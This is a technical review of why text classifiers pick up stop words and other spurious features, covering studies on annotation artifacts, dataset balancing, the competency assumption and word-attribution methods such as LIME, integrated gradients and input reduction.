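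It is hard to tell from these accuracies how much stop words affect predictions on normal text. A shuffled list of stop words is unlike anything in the training data, so a model might give nearly all such lists the same label. Its accuracy would then be close to 50 percent even if its scores still separated positive from negative quite well. On the other hand, the lists contain no other words, so a weak association with one label can decide the prediction for a list but may have no effect on the prediction for a review that also contains "superb".

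To avoid the strange input, Liusie and colleagues ran a second test on complete texts from Twitter. They ranked the texts by the counting score, using the stop-word shares from IMDB, and checked how the positive labels were spread over the ranking. If the score is unrelated to the label, the lower half of the ranking should contain about half of the positive texts. That was roughly true of the correct labels, so the IMDB pattern did not carry over to Twitter. But the model without pretraining still tended to give positive labels to texts that ranked high on the IMDB score. BERT showed this tendency only mildly.

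Liusie and colleagues conclude that the stop-word bias contributes to the drop in accuracy on new kinds of text, and that pretraining makes a model less prone to the bias. The second conclusion fits both tests. The first is less secure because the ranked tweets differ in their content words as well as their stop words, so the result shows only a correlation between the score and the predictions. During pretraining, a model also learns about words that are rare in film reviews, and this alone could explain why BERT lost less accuracy than the other model between IMDB and Twitter (23.0 points against 29.1). Retraining without stop words and testing on Twitter again would have shown how much of the loss the stop words cause.

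### Taking the words out

The lists of stop words that people delete before training a classifier come from document search in the 1950s and later, where leaving out the most common words made stored files 30 to 50 percent smaller (Dickinson, 2026, *Stop Removing Stopwords*). Nobody designed the lists to make classifiers more accurate. Search engines have since largely stopped using them, but they carried over to text classification, along with the belief that they remove noise.

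Dickinson tested this belief on majority opinions of the US Supreme Court. He predicted whether a decision was liberal or conservative, using 7,668 opinions, and whether it rested on constitutional law, using 7,001. His classifier was a logistic regression on single words, word pairs and word triples, with lower weights for those that occur in many documents. He measured performance with F1, which combines the share of predictions for a label that are right with the share of texts with that label that the model finds. With no words deleted, the classifier scored 0.68 on political direction and 0.92 on constitutional law, using about 700 opinions per task that he had kept out of training.

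He then deleted the words on three common lists, from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), NLTK and spaCy. He tried each list on both tasks, with and without word triples. F1 fell in all twelve tests, by 0.0048 to 0.0168 for ideology and by 0.0013 to 0.0057 for the type of law. None of the drops was statistically significant by itself, and the smallest corresponds to roughly one opinion. The twelve results are also weaker evidence than twelve independent tests would be, because the lists share many words and the two tasks share most of their opinions. In these tests, deletion did not help and may have done slight harm.

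The standard lists might be bad, so Dickinson tried to build better ones. He deleted each word in the classifier's vocabulary (about 18,500 per task, mostly content words) from all the training opinions, one at a time, refitting the classifier and recording the change in F1 each time. He also repeated part of the procedure with a different division of the opinions to see how much the results varied by chance. Deleting a word raised F1 by more than the typical chance variation for only 78 words in the ideology task and 95 in the type-of-law task.

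Deleting the 78 words together changed F1 on the held-out opinions by +0.0023 (95 percent confidence interval −0.0124 to +0.0170). Deleting the 95 words changed it by +0.0001. Deleting either list could still raise or lower F1 slightly, but there are too few opinions to detect such a small effect.

The gains from deleting each of the 78 words separately added up to 0.1066, but deleting them all together gained only 0.0083, even on the opinions that Dickinson had used to select the words. The sum was much larger because it counted the same opinions repeatedly. The 78 separate deletions changed a prediction 2,890 times, but these changes involved only 330 of the 6,902 opinions, so the prediction for each of the 330 changed with almost nine different deletions on average.

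Some texts lie so near the decision boundary that almost any change would flip their classification. If each of ten deletions corrects the classification of the same opinion, all ten words get credit, but deleting them together can correct it only once. A long list of words that "matter" to a classifier may therefore reflect a small pool of such texts.

Deleting a word also changes which phrases the classifier can use. Its features span at most three consecutive words, so it can represent "cruel and unusual punishment" as a unit only if "and" is removed. But deleting words can also erase a distinction. The US Constitution has a Privileges and Immunities Clause in Article IV and a Privileges or Immunities Clause in the Fourteenth Amendment. Standard stop lists contain both "and" and "or", so both names become "privileges immunities", and a researcher can no longer tell which clause drives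 a prediction.

In the ideology task, deleting "and" raised F1 by 0.0019, while deleting "or" lowered it by almost exactly the same amount, although both are very common conjunctions that appear on every standard list. Dickinson tried to predict the effect of a deletion from nine properties of the word, such as its frequency and the variety of its neighbours, and failed almost completely. He attributes this failure to the true differences between words, which were too small for his measurements to detect.

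These results may be compatible with those of Liusie and colleagues, because the two experiments measure different things. Liusie and colleagues tested how well stop words predict labels by themselves, and found that they can predict the label of three Yelp reviews in four. Dickinson tested what stop words add to all the other words. Suppose both "was" and "refund" are more common in negative reviews. A classifier can then learn something from "was" alone, but if "was" is deleted, it can still use "refund". Court opinions are long, so the remaining words can easily make up for the missing ones. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, because Dickinson did not train a classifier on stop words alone and Liusie and colleagues did not train one without them.

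### News reports and opinion pieces

In 2025, Schmidt-Colberg, Burkard and colleagues reported both kinds of test on the same texts in *Function Words as Stable Features for German Opinion Articles Classification*. They collected 300 news reports and 300 opinion pieces from German news sites and used a support vector machine, a standard classifier designed to separate two classes by the widest gap. They trained it separately on the function words, on all the words, and on all the words except the function words.

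Here the classifier is meant to use function words. A news report and a commentary on the same event may share most of their nouns, but a commentary has to argue, which requires words such as "but", "although" and "should". Schmidt-Colberg and colleagues expected such words to be less tied to particular topics or newspapers than content words are. They therefore split the articles into training and test sets in three ways: at random, with no publisher in both sets, and with no topic in both sets. The table gives the average F1.

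| Words used | Random split | New publishers | New topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function words only | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| All words | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| All except function words | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

With a random split, a classifier scores 0.88 using function words alone, yet removing them from the full text lowers the score by only 0.01. Function words and content words therefore seem to carry much of the same information, which could reconcile the two earlier studies. This overlap shrinks when the test articles come from new publishers or cover new topics. Removing function words then lowers the score by 0.06 for new publishers and 0.08 for new topics, because content words predict less well. The score for nouns alone falls from 0.87 to below 0.70 on both of these splits, whereas the score for auxiliary verbs alone stays between 0.82 and 0.84 on all three.

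In the main comparison, the classifier using only function words still worked well on new publishers, although the one using all the words did better. It did less well in one variant, where all the news reports came from news agencies. Its average F1 on new publishers was then 0.79, and scores varied widely between rounds of testing, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

The collection is also small. Each round tested about 120 articles, so a difference of 0.01 is about one article. The list of function words is unusually long, with 4,568 entries. Schmidt-Colberg and colleagues say that they did not check all of it by hand and that some entries may not be true function words.

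The stop-word pattern in the IMDB film reviews disappeared on Twitter, while the German one still held in a different newspaper. This may be partly because two newspapers are more alike than a film review and a tweet. But the labels also differ. Whether a text reports or argues affects its grammar directly, and much more than whether a reviewer liked a film. How well a function word predicts a label on new texts therefore depends as much on the label as on the word.

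### Who wrote it

Function words were first used as evidence to decide who wrote a text. Suddaby and Ross (2026), in *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?*, trace their central role to Mosteller and Wallace, who in 1963 studied twelve *Federalist Papers* that either James Madison or Alexander Hamilton might have written. Mosteller and Wallace compared how often each man used 70 function words and concluded that Madison probably wrote the disputed papers. The subject matter was little help because both men wrote about the same constitution. But every writer has to use "the", "of" and "and", and the rates differ from person to person.

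Suddaby and Ross applied the same idea to the old claim that Percy Shelley, not his wife Mary, wrote *Frankenstein*. Their main method, Burrows' Delta, compares how often the disputed text and each candidate author use the most frequent words in a collection, and the author with the closest rates is the predicted one. With 200 words, the distance from *Frankenstein* to Mary Shelley's other novels was 0.642. Her father, William Godwin, came second at 0.840, and Percy Shelley's prose was at 0.938. The result was the same with other numbers of words and another measure of distance.

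To check the method, Suddaby and Ross removed each text in turn and treated its author as unknown. Delta identified the right author 96 percent of the time, with one error. A support vector machine was right only 79 percent of the time. It attributed both of Percy Shelley's novels to Mary, the very mistake that would matter here, so Suddaby and Ross give its results less weight.

Even in authorship attribution, word counts reflect more than who wrote the text. Suddaby and Ross left out pronouns because they depend too much on genre and topic. In some analyses, they also dropped words that appeared in fewer than 70 percent of the texts, since a list of the most frequent words soon includes some that belong to a particular story. Percy Shelley's essays differed so much from his novels that including them made the attributions less accurate, and his poetry needed a separate profile.

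Function words can therefore carry information about the writer, the genre and the topic at once. Someone trying to identify an author can choose to compare books of similar genre and period. Collections of online reviews rarely allow that control, so a difference in how often "was" occurs between positive and negative reviews may come partly from who wrote them and what kind of review they wrote.

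## Why does training teach a classifier to use such words, and when is that a mistake?

Training does not start from the meanings of words. For a simple classifier such as logistic regression, the training program takes a labelled text, computes the probability p that it is positive and compares this with the correct label y, which is 1 for positive and 0 for negative. It then changes the weight of every word in the text by

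η · (y − p) · (number of times the word occurs in the text)

where η is a small step size. If a negative review contains "awful" and "was" once each, both weights fall by the same amount. Over thousands of reviews, "awful" ends up with a much more negative weight because few positive reviews contain it and push the weight back up. "Was" occurs in plenty of both kinds, so most of its changes cancel. But if it is slightly more common in negative reviews, it will tend to keep a small negative weight.

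### What a common word is worth

We can express the usefulness of a word in bits. If a label is positive with probability q, the uncertainty about it is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

When both labels are equally common, the uncertainty about a text's label is 1 bit before we look at the text. Suppose a word occurs in half of all texts, and 55 percent of those texts are positive. Then 45 percent of the texts without the word must be positive. Whether or not the word is present, the remaining uncertainty is H(0.55) = 0.9928 bits, so checking for the word provides 0.0072 bits per text.

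A more predictive word might occur in only 0.1 percent of texts, 90 percent of them positive. In those texts, the uncertainty falls to H(0.9) = 0.469 bits, a gain of 0.531 bits. Averaged over all texts, however, the gain is only about 0.0005 bits. The common word's average gain is almost 14 times as large.

Training usually minimises the average log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. A model with no other features could lower its log loss by exactly these amounts, in bits. It would reach 55 percent accuracy with the common word alone and 50.08 percent with the rare word alone.

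This comparison overstates the importance of function words. English has only a few dozen words this common but thousands of rare ones, so the rare words together can provide far more information. Different words also carry some of the same information, which may be why deleting stop words harmed Dickinson's classifiers so little. Still, if "was" adds any information to what the other words provide, training can improve the classifier by giving it some weight.

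### Habits of the people who write the examples

Some uneven splits come from how people build a dataset. In natural language inference, the task behind MNLI, the first sentence of each pair is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. The labels are entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction and neutral. For SNLI, an older dataset for the same task, crowdworkers read a premise, such as a photo caption, and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

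Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a fastText classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67.0 percent of the SNLI test set correctly, even though nobody can tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without knowing the premise. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3 percent. On MNLI, the classifier scored between 52 and 54 percent, compared with about 35 percent for the most common label.

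The workers apparently took shortcuts. To write a contradiction, many negated something, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became signs of that label. For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral sentences, they often added a purpose, as in "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family". Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts and suspect that the instructions encouraged some of them, because the sample hypotheses in the instructions included "There are animals outdoors" for entailment and a neutral sentence ending in "to catch a stick".

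They also retested three leading models that did read the premise. The best one classified 86.5 percent of the SNLI test set correctly, but its accuracy was 93.4 percent on the examples that fastText had got right and 72.7 percent on the others. The gap suggests that the models used the same patterns, though part of it could arise because the second group is harder for other reasons.

Removing the patterns afterwards is difficult. If we delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains only in neutral and entailed sentences and becomes a sign of those labels instead.

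Datasets written by language models have similar artifacts. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) describes a test in which BERT learned from SNLI's human-written hypotheses alone. It then scored 72 percent on other SNLI hypotheses but 88 percent on hypotheses written by GPT-4, so the human patterns were even more predictive in GPT-4's sentences. The word "there" predicted entailment in the generated datasets. This may be because language models often copy features of the examples in their prompts, much as SNLI's workers may have copied their instructions.

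Researchers have also tried to reduce the effect of artifacts during training. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses a second model that is given only the hypothesis. Examples that this model classifies confidently count less in the main model's training, so the main model learns more from the rest. The second model's strongest signs of contradiction were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". Leaving out the reweighting lowered the main model's SNLI accuracy by 0.20 percentage points. This is weak evidence about whether reweighting made the main model rely less on artifacts, because the SNLI test set contains the same artifacts as the training set.

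*SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, may be free of simple artifacts. Given only the hypotheses, two models built on Google's Gemma had F1 scores of 21 to 29 percent, below the 33.3 percent expected from guessing. But this is evidence of clean data only if the models had trained on hypotheses from the same dataset, since they could not otherwise have learned its writers' habits. A model can also score below chance by giving nearly every sentence the same label.

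Nobody asks a reviewer to write a complaint about a given film, so any link between "was" and negative reviews must come from something other than the writer's instructions. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports that negation is associated with contradiction in crowdsourced inference data but not in text written under more natural conditions.

### Features that are easy to extract

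Several features may predict the label, and a model does not always use the most reliable one. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that the choice depends on how easily the model can extract each feature and how many training examples show that the less reliable one fails.

The first test used sequences of ten numbers. The correct label depended on a target feature, but in the initial training set every sequence with the target also contained a 2, and no other sequence did. Later training sets also included sequences that contained a 2 but not the target. When the target was "contains a 1", the model stopped making errors once these sequences made up 0.1 percent of the training examples. When the target was "the first number equals the last", the model kept making errors even when they made up a large part of the training set.

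Lovering and colleagues measured how easily a model can extract a feature by training it to detect the feature and computing how many bits someone would need to transmit the correct answers with the model's help. Fewer bits are needed when the model learns quickly. The feature "contains a 1" required 0.29 kilobits, and "the first number equals the last" required 398 kilobits.

Then they fine-tuned pretrained models to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. For example, "ever" is allowed in "No student who was wrong ever resigned" but not in "The student who was not wrong ever resigned". Both sentences contain a negation, so the model has to learn where the negation must appear. In the initial training data, however, "no" or "not" occurred in all the grammatical sentences and in none of the ungrammatical ones. Other tests used tense or sentence length as the misleading feature.

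Across 20 pairs of features, the easier the target was to extract compared with the misleading feature, the fewer counterexamples the models needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another transformer. Both models relied on the misleading features even though they could learn every target feature in isolation.

This helps explain why classifiers use function words. The model receives "was" as a single token, but it must combine many words to recognise faint praise or irony. However, the sentences came from templates, and Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not show that easy extraction causes a model to use a feature. They suggest testing this by first training a model on another task that makes the target feature easier to extract.

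They also suspect that fine-tuning may fail to bring out a feature that is still hard to extract after pretraining. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests transfer from pretraining to fine-tuning with modular multiplication, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Some fine-tuning tasks use divisors from pretraining, so the model can reuse its features. Others use new divisors that share no prime factors with the old ones, so the model may have to learn new features.

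### What pretraining changes

Pretraining could help by teaching a model more features or by changing which ones it prefers. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) separated these effects in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They pretrained versions of RoBERTa on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the public RoBERTa, whose training text they estimate at 30 billion words.

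Each model was then fine-tuned on sentences for which two rules gave the same labels. In one task, every positive sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contained "the", and every negative sentence had neither. Each test sentence had only one of the two features, so the predictions showed which rule the model had learned.

When only one rule fitted the training data, most of the models could learn it, including those with little pretraining. When both a grammatical rule and a surface rule fitted, such as checking for "the", the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface rule. Only the public RoBERTa consistently preferred grammatical rules, though it still often chose the surface rule. In the tasks with "the", it usually ignored the word, even though the word's presence predicted the training labels perfectly.

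A few counterexamples changed the result. The models pretrained on 1 billion words began to rely mainly on the grammatical rule when between 0.1 and 0.3 percent of the fine-tuning examples contradicted the surface rule. Models pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3 and 1 percent, but 1 percent was not enough for those pretrained on 1 million.

Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to represent grammatical features early and learn to prefer them much later. This fits Liusie and colleagues' finding that pretraining weakened the stop-word bias. However, Warstadt and colleagues tested only one model at the largest size, and its training text also included news and web pages, so the amount of text may not be the only cause of the preference.

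In the test, the models could also use a grammatical rule that was always right, but sentiment has no comparably simple rule. When a pretrained model's prediction for a review is uncertain, giving "was" a little weight can still lower the model's average error.

### The competency assumption

Using function words can help a classifier predict labels on texts like those in its training set. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the classifier is for. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) takes a strict view, defining a competency problem as a task in which no single feature gives any information about the label. If the labels are positive and negative, half of the texts containing any given word would have to be positive.

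Gardner and colleagues argue that this is the right assumption for language understanding because context can change the effect of any word. Even "amazing" can occur in a complaint, after a negation or in sarcasm. On this view, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. They accept that such correlations help someone who just wants to classify reviews accurately, but object to them in tests of whether a machine understands language.

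They also give a mathematical argument that real datasets will violate the assumption. Suppose a word is equally common in positive and negative texts, but the people collecting the texts reject a share r of the negative ones that contain it. For every 50 positive texts with the word, 50 · (1 − r) negative ones remain, so the share of positive texts is

p = 50 / (50 + 50 · (1 − r)) = 1/(2 − r)

If r is 8 percent, p is about 52 percent. Gardner and colleagues claim only that many human biases have a similar result, not that people literally reject texts in this way.

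Collecting more texts in the same way does not bring p back to 50 percent. It only makes the deviation easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues measure the evidence for a deviation with

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p is the observed share of one label among the word's occurrences, p₀ is the share expected without bias and n is the number of occurrences. The denominator is the typical size of chance variation. With p = 0.52 and p₀ = 0.5, a word that occurs 10,000 times has z = 0.02/0.005 = 4. With 100 occurrences, z = 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, which is well within chance.

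If we had chosen one word in advance, a z of 4 would be strong evidence of bias, since chance produces a value that high only about once in 30,000 cases. But SNLI has a vocabulary of 28,000 words, so we should expect about one such word even in unbiased data. Gardner and colleagues therefore use a stricter threshold, equivalent to about z = 5. A word with a 52 percent share would have to occur more than 15,000 times to pass it.

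This statistic ranks words differently from pointwise mutual information, which Gururangan and colleagues used. Pointwise mutual information here compares a label's share among texts containing a word with its share among all texts. If the common word from the information calculation occurs in 5,000 of 10,000 texts and the rare one in 10, the common word has z = 7.1 and the rare one z = 2.5. Pointwise mutual information ranks the rare word higher because its 90 percent is further from 50 percent than the common word's 55 percent. Gururangan and colleagues reduced this problem by adding 100 to every count, which pulls the estimates for rare words towards the average.

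In SNLI, where p₀ is one third, "for" and "to" have the highest z for the neutral label. People use these words to add a purpose, as in the sentence about the bamboo sticks. "There" has the highest z for entailment. So even the function words in the SNLI list may reflect the workers' recipes.

To see whether a model had learned these associations, Gardner and colleagues gave ALBERT, a fine-tuned transformer, single words as input. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z with the 50 words with the lowest. On average, the model gave the label a higher probability for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They caution that a model may treat a word differently in a sentence. The averages also combine function words with content words, so we can't tell how much "for" or "to" contributed.

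### Correlation without a cause

A word can correlate with a label even though changing the word would not change the label. It can also affect the label without correlating with it. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows both with an artificial grammar that produces sentences such as "The pizza was delicious". Each sentence has a subject, a linking verb that may be negated, and an adjective.

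If reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" predicts a positive label, even though replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a given sentence doesn't change its sentiment. Eisenstein considers this kind of correlation the most worrying because it can easily reverse among people with different tastes.

Suppose that 10 percent of positive sentences and 10 percent of negative ones contain a negation. "Isn't" is equally common with both labels, so it predicts nothing by itself, but changing "is" to "isn't" still reverses the sentiment of a sentence. A favourable adjective does predict the label, because 90 percent of the sentences that contain one are positive. For neither negations nor adjectives to predict the label by themselves, half of all positive sentences and half of all negative ones would have to be negated, which is not true of any ordinary collection of reviews.

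The competency assumption therefore fails even when the data are collected without bias. Eisenstein concludes that a correlation is at most a warning sign, and that deciding whether it is harmful requires knowledge of the task. He recommends focusing on words that correlate with the label even though changing them should not affect it.

He also points out a difficulty with objecting to function words in particular. Both "delicious" and "isn't" affect the label, and neither of the two criteria distinguishes them, so people who want a model to learn sentiment from "delicious" but not from "isn't" need a further reason. One possible reason is that a model for many tasks should associate each word with only a few labels.

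### The limits of balancing

Adding or removing examples until every word is equally common with each label removes correlations with single words, but a model can still rely on combinations of words. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a tiny training set as an example: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, but a model can memorise the pairs and then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

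Balancing pairs of words as well is not enough, because longer phrases can mislead a model in the same way. If the longest text has n words and we balance every combination of up to n words, each complete text is as likely to be positive as negative, so there is nothing left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the misleading correlations and keep the useful ones.

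They also doubt that we should want this. Texts often leave out information the reader needs, and people then fall back on what is usually true, for example that people are happy to receive a gift. A model that had never learned such regularities would be worse at understanding ordinary texts. But they do not want models to use social stereotypes as defaults.

A default can also produce unjustified confidence. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a fine-tuned RoBERTa the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought". A reader can't tell whether the surprise was pleasant, but the model classified the sentence as positive with 99.99 percent confidence. They suggest letting models decline to answer in such cases, and training them on more examples of negation, sarcasm and other contexts that change the effect of a word.

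Partial balancing can still help, which supports the competency assumption. Gardner and colleagues examined a subset of SNLI that other researchers had selected because a model was unsure about its examples during training. Models trained on this subset had generalised better than models trained on all of SNLI, and far fewer words correlated with a label in the subset than in a random sample of the same size. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some harmful correlations, and object only to the goal of removing all of them.

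### Necessary but not sufficient

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) divides the disputed features into two kinds using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing a feature that is present would change the correct label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text with a different label would produce the label in question.

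In a film review, the director's name scores low on both necessity and sufficiency. Joshi and colleagues call such features irrelevant, and a model should ignore them. The word "not" is often necessary, because replacing it can reverse the meaning, but it is not sufficient, because its effect depends on what it negates. Joshi and colleagues call both kinds of feature spurious because neither is sufficient. A model should still use "not", but it is a mistake to use the word without its context.

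Joshi and colleagues found that balancing the labels works differently for irrelevant features than for necessary ones. Their irrelevant feature was two exclamation marks at the end of a hypothesis in MNLI, and their necessary one was word overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. They balanced the labels among examples with and without each feature, trained RoBERTa on one group and tested it on the other.

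It made little difference which group the model had trained on for the exclamation marks. But a model trained on high-overlap examples did poorly on low-overlap ones, even though overlap had not predicted the label in training. Joshi and colleagues explain that low-overlap examples require other knowledge, such as that northern Canada is cold. Removing information about overlap from the model's internal vectors also lowered the model's accuracy considerably, while removing information about the exclamation marks did not.

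The distinction is easier to define than to measure, because estimating either probability requires people to judge how an edit changes the correct label. The two features in these experiments differ in complexity as well as necessity, since a pair of exclamation marks is much simpler than word overlap.

### "Not", "was" and "the" in a film review

Suppose "not" and "was" are more common in negative reviews and "the" is slightly more common in positive ones, with enough occurrences to rule out chance. The table shows which of these links count as spurious under different definitions, including two looser ones that Schwartz and Stanovsky found in other researchers' work: a link that exists for no apparent reason, and one that doesn't hold in new contexts.

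| Definition of a spurious link | "not" | "was" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single word predicts the label (Gardner and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The word predicts the label, but changing it leaves the label alone (Eisenstein) | No | Yes, if the alternative is "is" | Yes |
| The link has no apparent reason | No | Debatable | Yes |
| The link fails in new contexts | Needs other data | Needs other data | Needs other data |
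| The word is not sufficient for the label (Joshi and colleagues) | Yes, but often necessary | Yes, and usually irrelevant | Yes, and usually irrelevant |

"Not" is the clearest example of a word that a classifier should use. Removing it from "This film is not good" reverses the verdict. But in a long review, a single "not" may concern a plot detail, and removing it wouldn't change the verdict. Whether a word is necessary therefore depends on the text it appears in, and any single figure for the necessity of "not" is an average over many reviews.

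The word "the" almost never affects whether a review is positive or negative. An exception is "This film is the bomb", which is slang for praise, while "This film is a bomb" means that it flopped. A model should recognise the phrase "the bomb", but that doesn't justify giving "the" a positive weight in every other review.

Whether relying on "was" is a mistake depends on which word would replace it. In Eisenstein's grammar, "is" and "was" belong to the same group of linking verbs, and exchanging them never changes the sentiment, while "wasn't" belongs to the opposite group. A test of necessity that replaces "was" with any word that fits would include "wasn't" and so overstate how much the tense matters. The flips that Ribeiro and colleagues found should be judged by comparing "was" with "is", an exchange that almost always leaves the correct label unchanged.

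A classifier can still make fewer errors by using the tense. Take 100 reviews that contain "was" and whose other words give no clue to the label, and suppose 55 are negative. Labelling all 100 negative gets 55 right, compared with about 50 for guessing. If "is" is equally weak evidence of a positive review, changing "was" to "is" flips all 100 predictions to positive, so the classifier now gets the 55 negative reviews wrong.

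## How are features that nobody expected found?

A test written by hand covers only the features that its author already suspects. Someone who thinks of negation can write pairs of reviews with and without "not", but few people would think to write a hundred pairs that differ only in "is" and "was". In *What do Deep Networks Like to Read?*, Pfeiffer, Kamath and colleagues (2019) object to the usual test sets because they check for properties, such as tense or sentence length, that someone has to choose in advance.

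The rule search by Ribeiro and colleagues does not require choosing a feature to test in advance, because it tries paraphrases until the classifier's output changes. But it can only find features that its paraphrases alter. Other methods start from the text itself or from the classifier's internal workings.

### Deleting one word at a time

The simplest of these methods, leave-one-out, needs only a text and a model that gives a probability for each label. It deletes each word in turn and records how much the probability of the original prediction falls. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, write the importance of a word xᵢ as

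g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

Here x is the full text, y is its predicted label, f is the probability of that label, and x₋ᵢ is the text without the word. The model stays fixed, whereas Dickinson refitted his classifier after each deletion.

Suppose a classifier adds up one weight per word, with −0.1 for "the", −0.2 for "film", +0.1 for "is", −0.3 for "was" and +0.5 for "watchable". "The film is watchable" then scores +0.3 and gets the positive label.

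| Edit | Score | Probability of positive | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.3 | 0.574 | |
| Delete "the" | +0.4 | 0.599 | −0.024 |
| Delete "film" | +0.5 | 0.622 | −0.048 |
| Delete "is" | +0.2 | 0.550 | 0.025 |
| Delete "watchable" | −0.2 | 0.450 | 0.124 |
| Replace "is" with "was" | −0.1 | 0.475 | 0.099 |

Leave-one-out gives a sensible ranking, with "watchable" far ahead and "is" close to zero. But replacing "is" with "was" has four times the effect of deleting it, and it flips the label. Deletion measures the weight of "is" alone, while replacement measures the difference between the weights of "is" and "was". If "is" had a weight of exactly zero, deleting it would change nothing, but the swap would still lower the score by 0.3. Deletion can't reveal the effect of "was" because that word isn't in the original sentence.

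Applying leave-one-out to many reviews would help, since some of them contain "was". If the classifier gave each word a fixed weight, this would be enough to discover the problem. In a transformer, however, "was" may have different effects in different reviews. Deleting a word also produces strings such as "The film watchable", which are unlike most training texts, so part of the change in probability may be due to the broken grammar.

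A sentence of n words requires n extra runs of the model. Feng and colleagues avoid this by using the gradient, which measures how fast and in which direction the output changes as the numbers in a word's vector change. They estimate the word's importance by multiplying the vector by its gradient and adding the products. One forward and backward pass covers the whole sentence. In their experiments, they selected the same words for deletion with this shortcut as with the full calculation.

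The gradient can also estimate the effect of replacing one word with another, such as "is" with "was". One subtracts the vector of "is" from the vector of "was" and multiplies the difference by the gradient. Ranking every word in the vocabulary as a substitute this way takes little computation, and a 2017 program called HotFlip uses gradients to find flips in a similar way. But "isn't" may well rank near the top, and that substitution should change the label, so someone still has to check the meaning.

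### LIME and integrated gradients

Deleting one word at a time can miss words that have similar effects. If a review contains both "awful" and "terrible", deleting either may change little because the other remains. LIME, published by the same researchers two years before the rule search, deletes many random sets of words instead. It records the model's output for each shortened text, then fits a simple additive model to these results, counting texts closer to the original more heavily. LIME returns a short list of words with weights.

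LIME's list is short so that people can take it in, but this makes LIME a poor tool for finding weak features. If it could report only two words for "The film is watchable", it would report "watchable" and "film". It also only deletes words, so it can't find the effect of changing "is" to "was".

Integrated gradients deals with a different weakness. When a model is almost certain, small changes to a word's vector may hardly affect the output, so the gradient is close to zero even for the word that made the model certain. The method therefore starts from a neutral input x′, often a row of zero vectors, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. It averages the gradient along the way:

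IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

A word's attribution is the sum of the results for all the numbers in its vector. The attributions of all the words add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the two outputs. For the score of "The film is watchable", the attributions are the four weights, which add up to +0.3.

The result depends on the starting point. If we start from "The film was watchable" instead of zeros, "is" gets an attribution of +0.4 and the other words get none. That is the right answer to the question about tense, but we have to suspect that tense matters before we can choose this starting point. The method also needs access to the model's gradients, which outsiders usually don't have.

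In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) call all of these local explanations because each concerns a single prediction. They also mention a common criticism that methods applied after training may give false explanations of models not designed to be explained. The effects of deleting more than one word give one reason to take this criticism seriously.

### Deleting words until the prediction changes

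Input reduction repeatedly deletes the least important word from a text, recalculating importance after each deletion, and stops just before the prediction would change. If the importance scores measure what they appear to measure, a few informative words should remain.

Feng and colleagues tried this on three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph, answering questions about a photograph, and natural language inference with SNLI. They shortened only the question or hypothesis, not the paragraph, photograph or premise. To find the shortest possible result, they explored up to five sequences of deletions at once.

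The reduced questions had 2.3 words on average, and the reduced hypotheses had 1.5. When asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model correctly answered his Colorado Springs experiments. When the question was reduced to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Feng and colleagues tested whether the remaining words meant anything to people, using 200 examples per task that the models had got right. One group of crowdworkers saw the originals and another saw the reduced versions. The table gives their accuracy in percent, except in the first row, which gives F1, a score that includes partial credit.

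| Task | Original | Reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| Questions about a photograph | 76.1 | 40.6 |
| Inference: entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| Inference: neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| Inference: contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 |

By construction, the models answered every example correctly in both versions. In another test, workers chose between the reduced version and one of the same length with words deleted at random. They preferred the reduced version 42 to 62 percent of the time, depending on the task, so it looked almost random to them.

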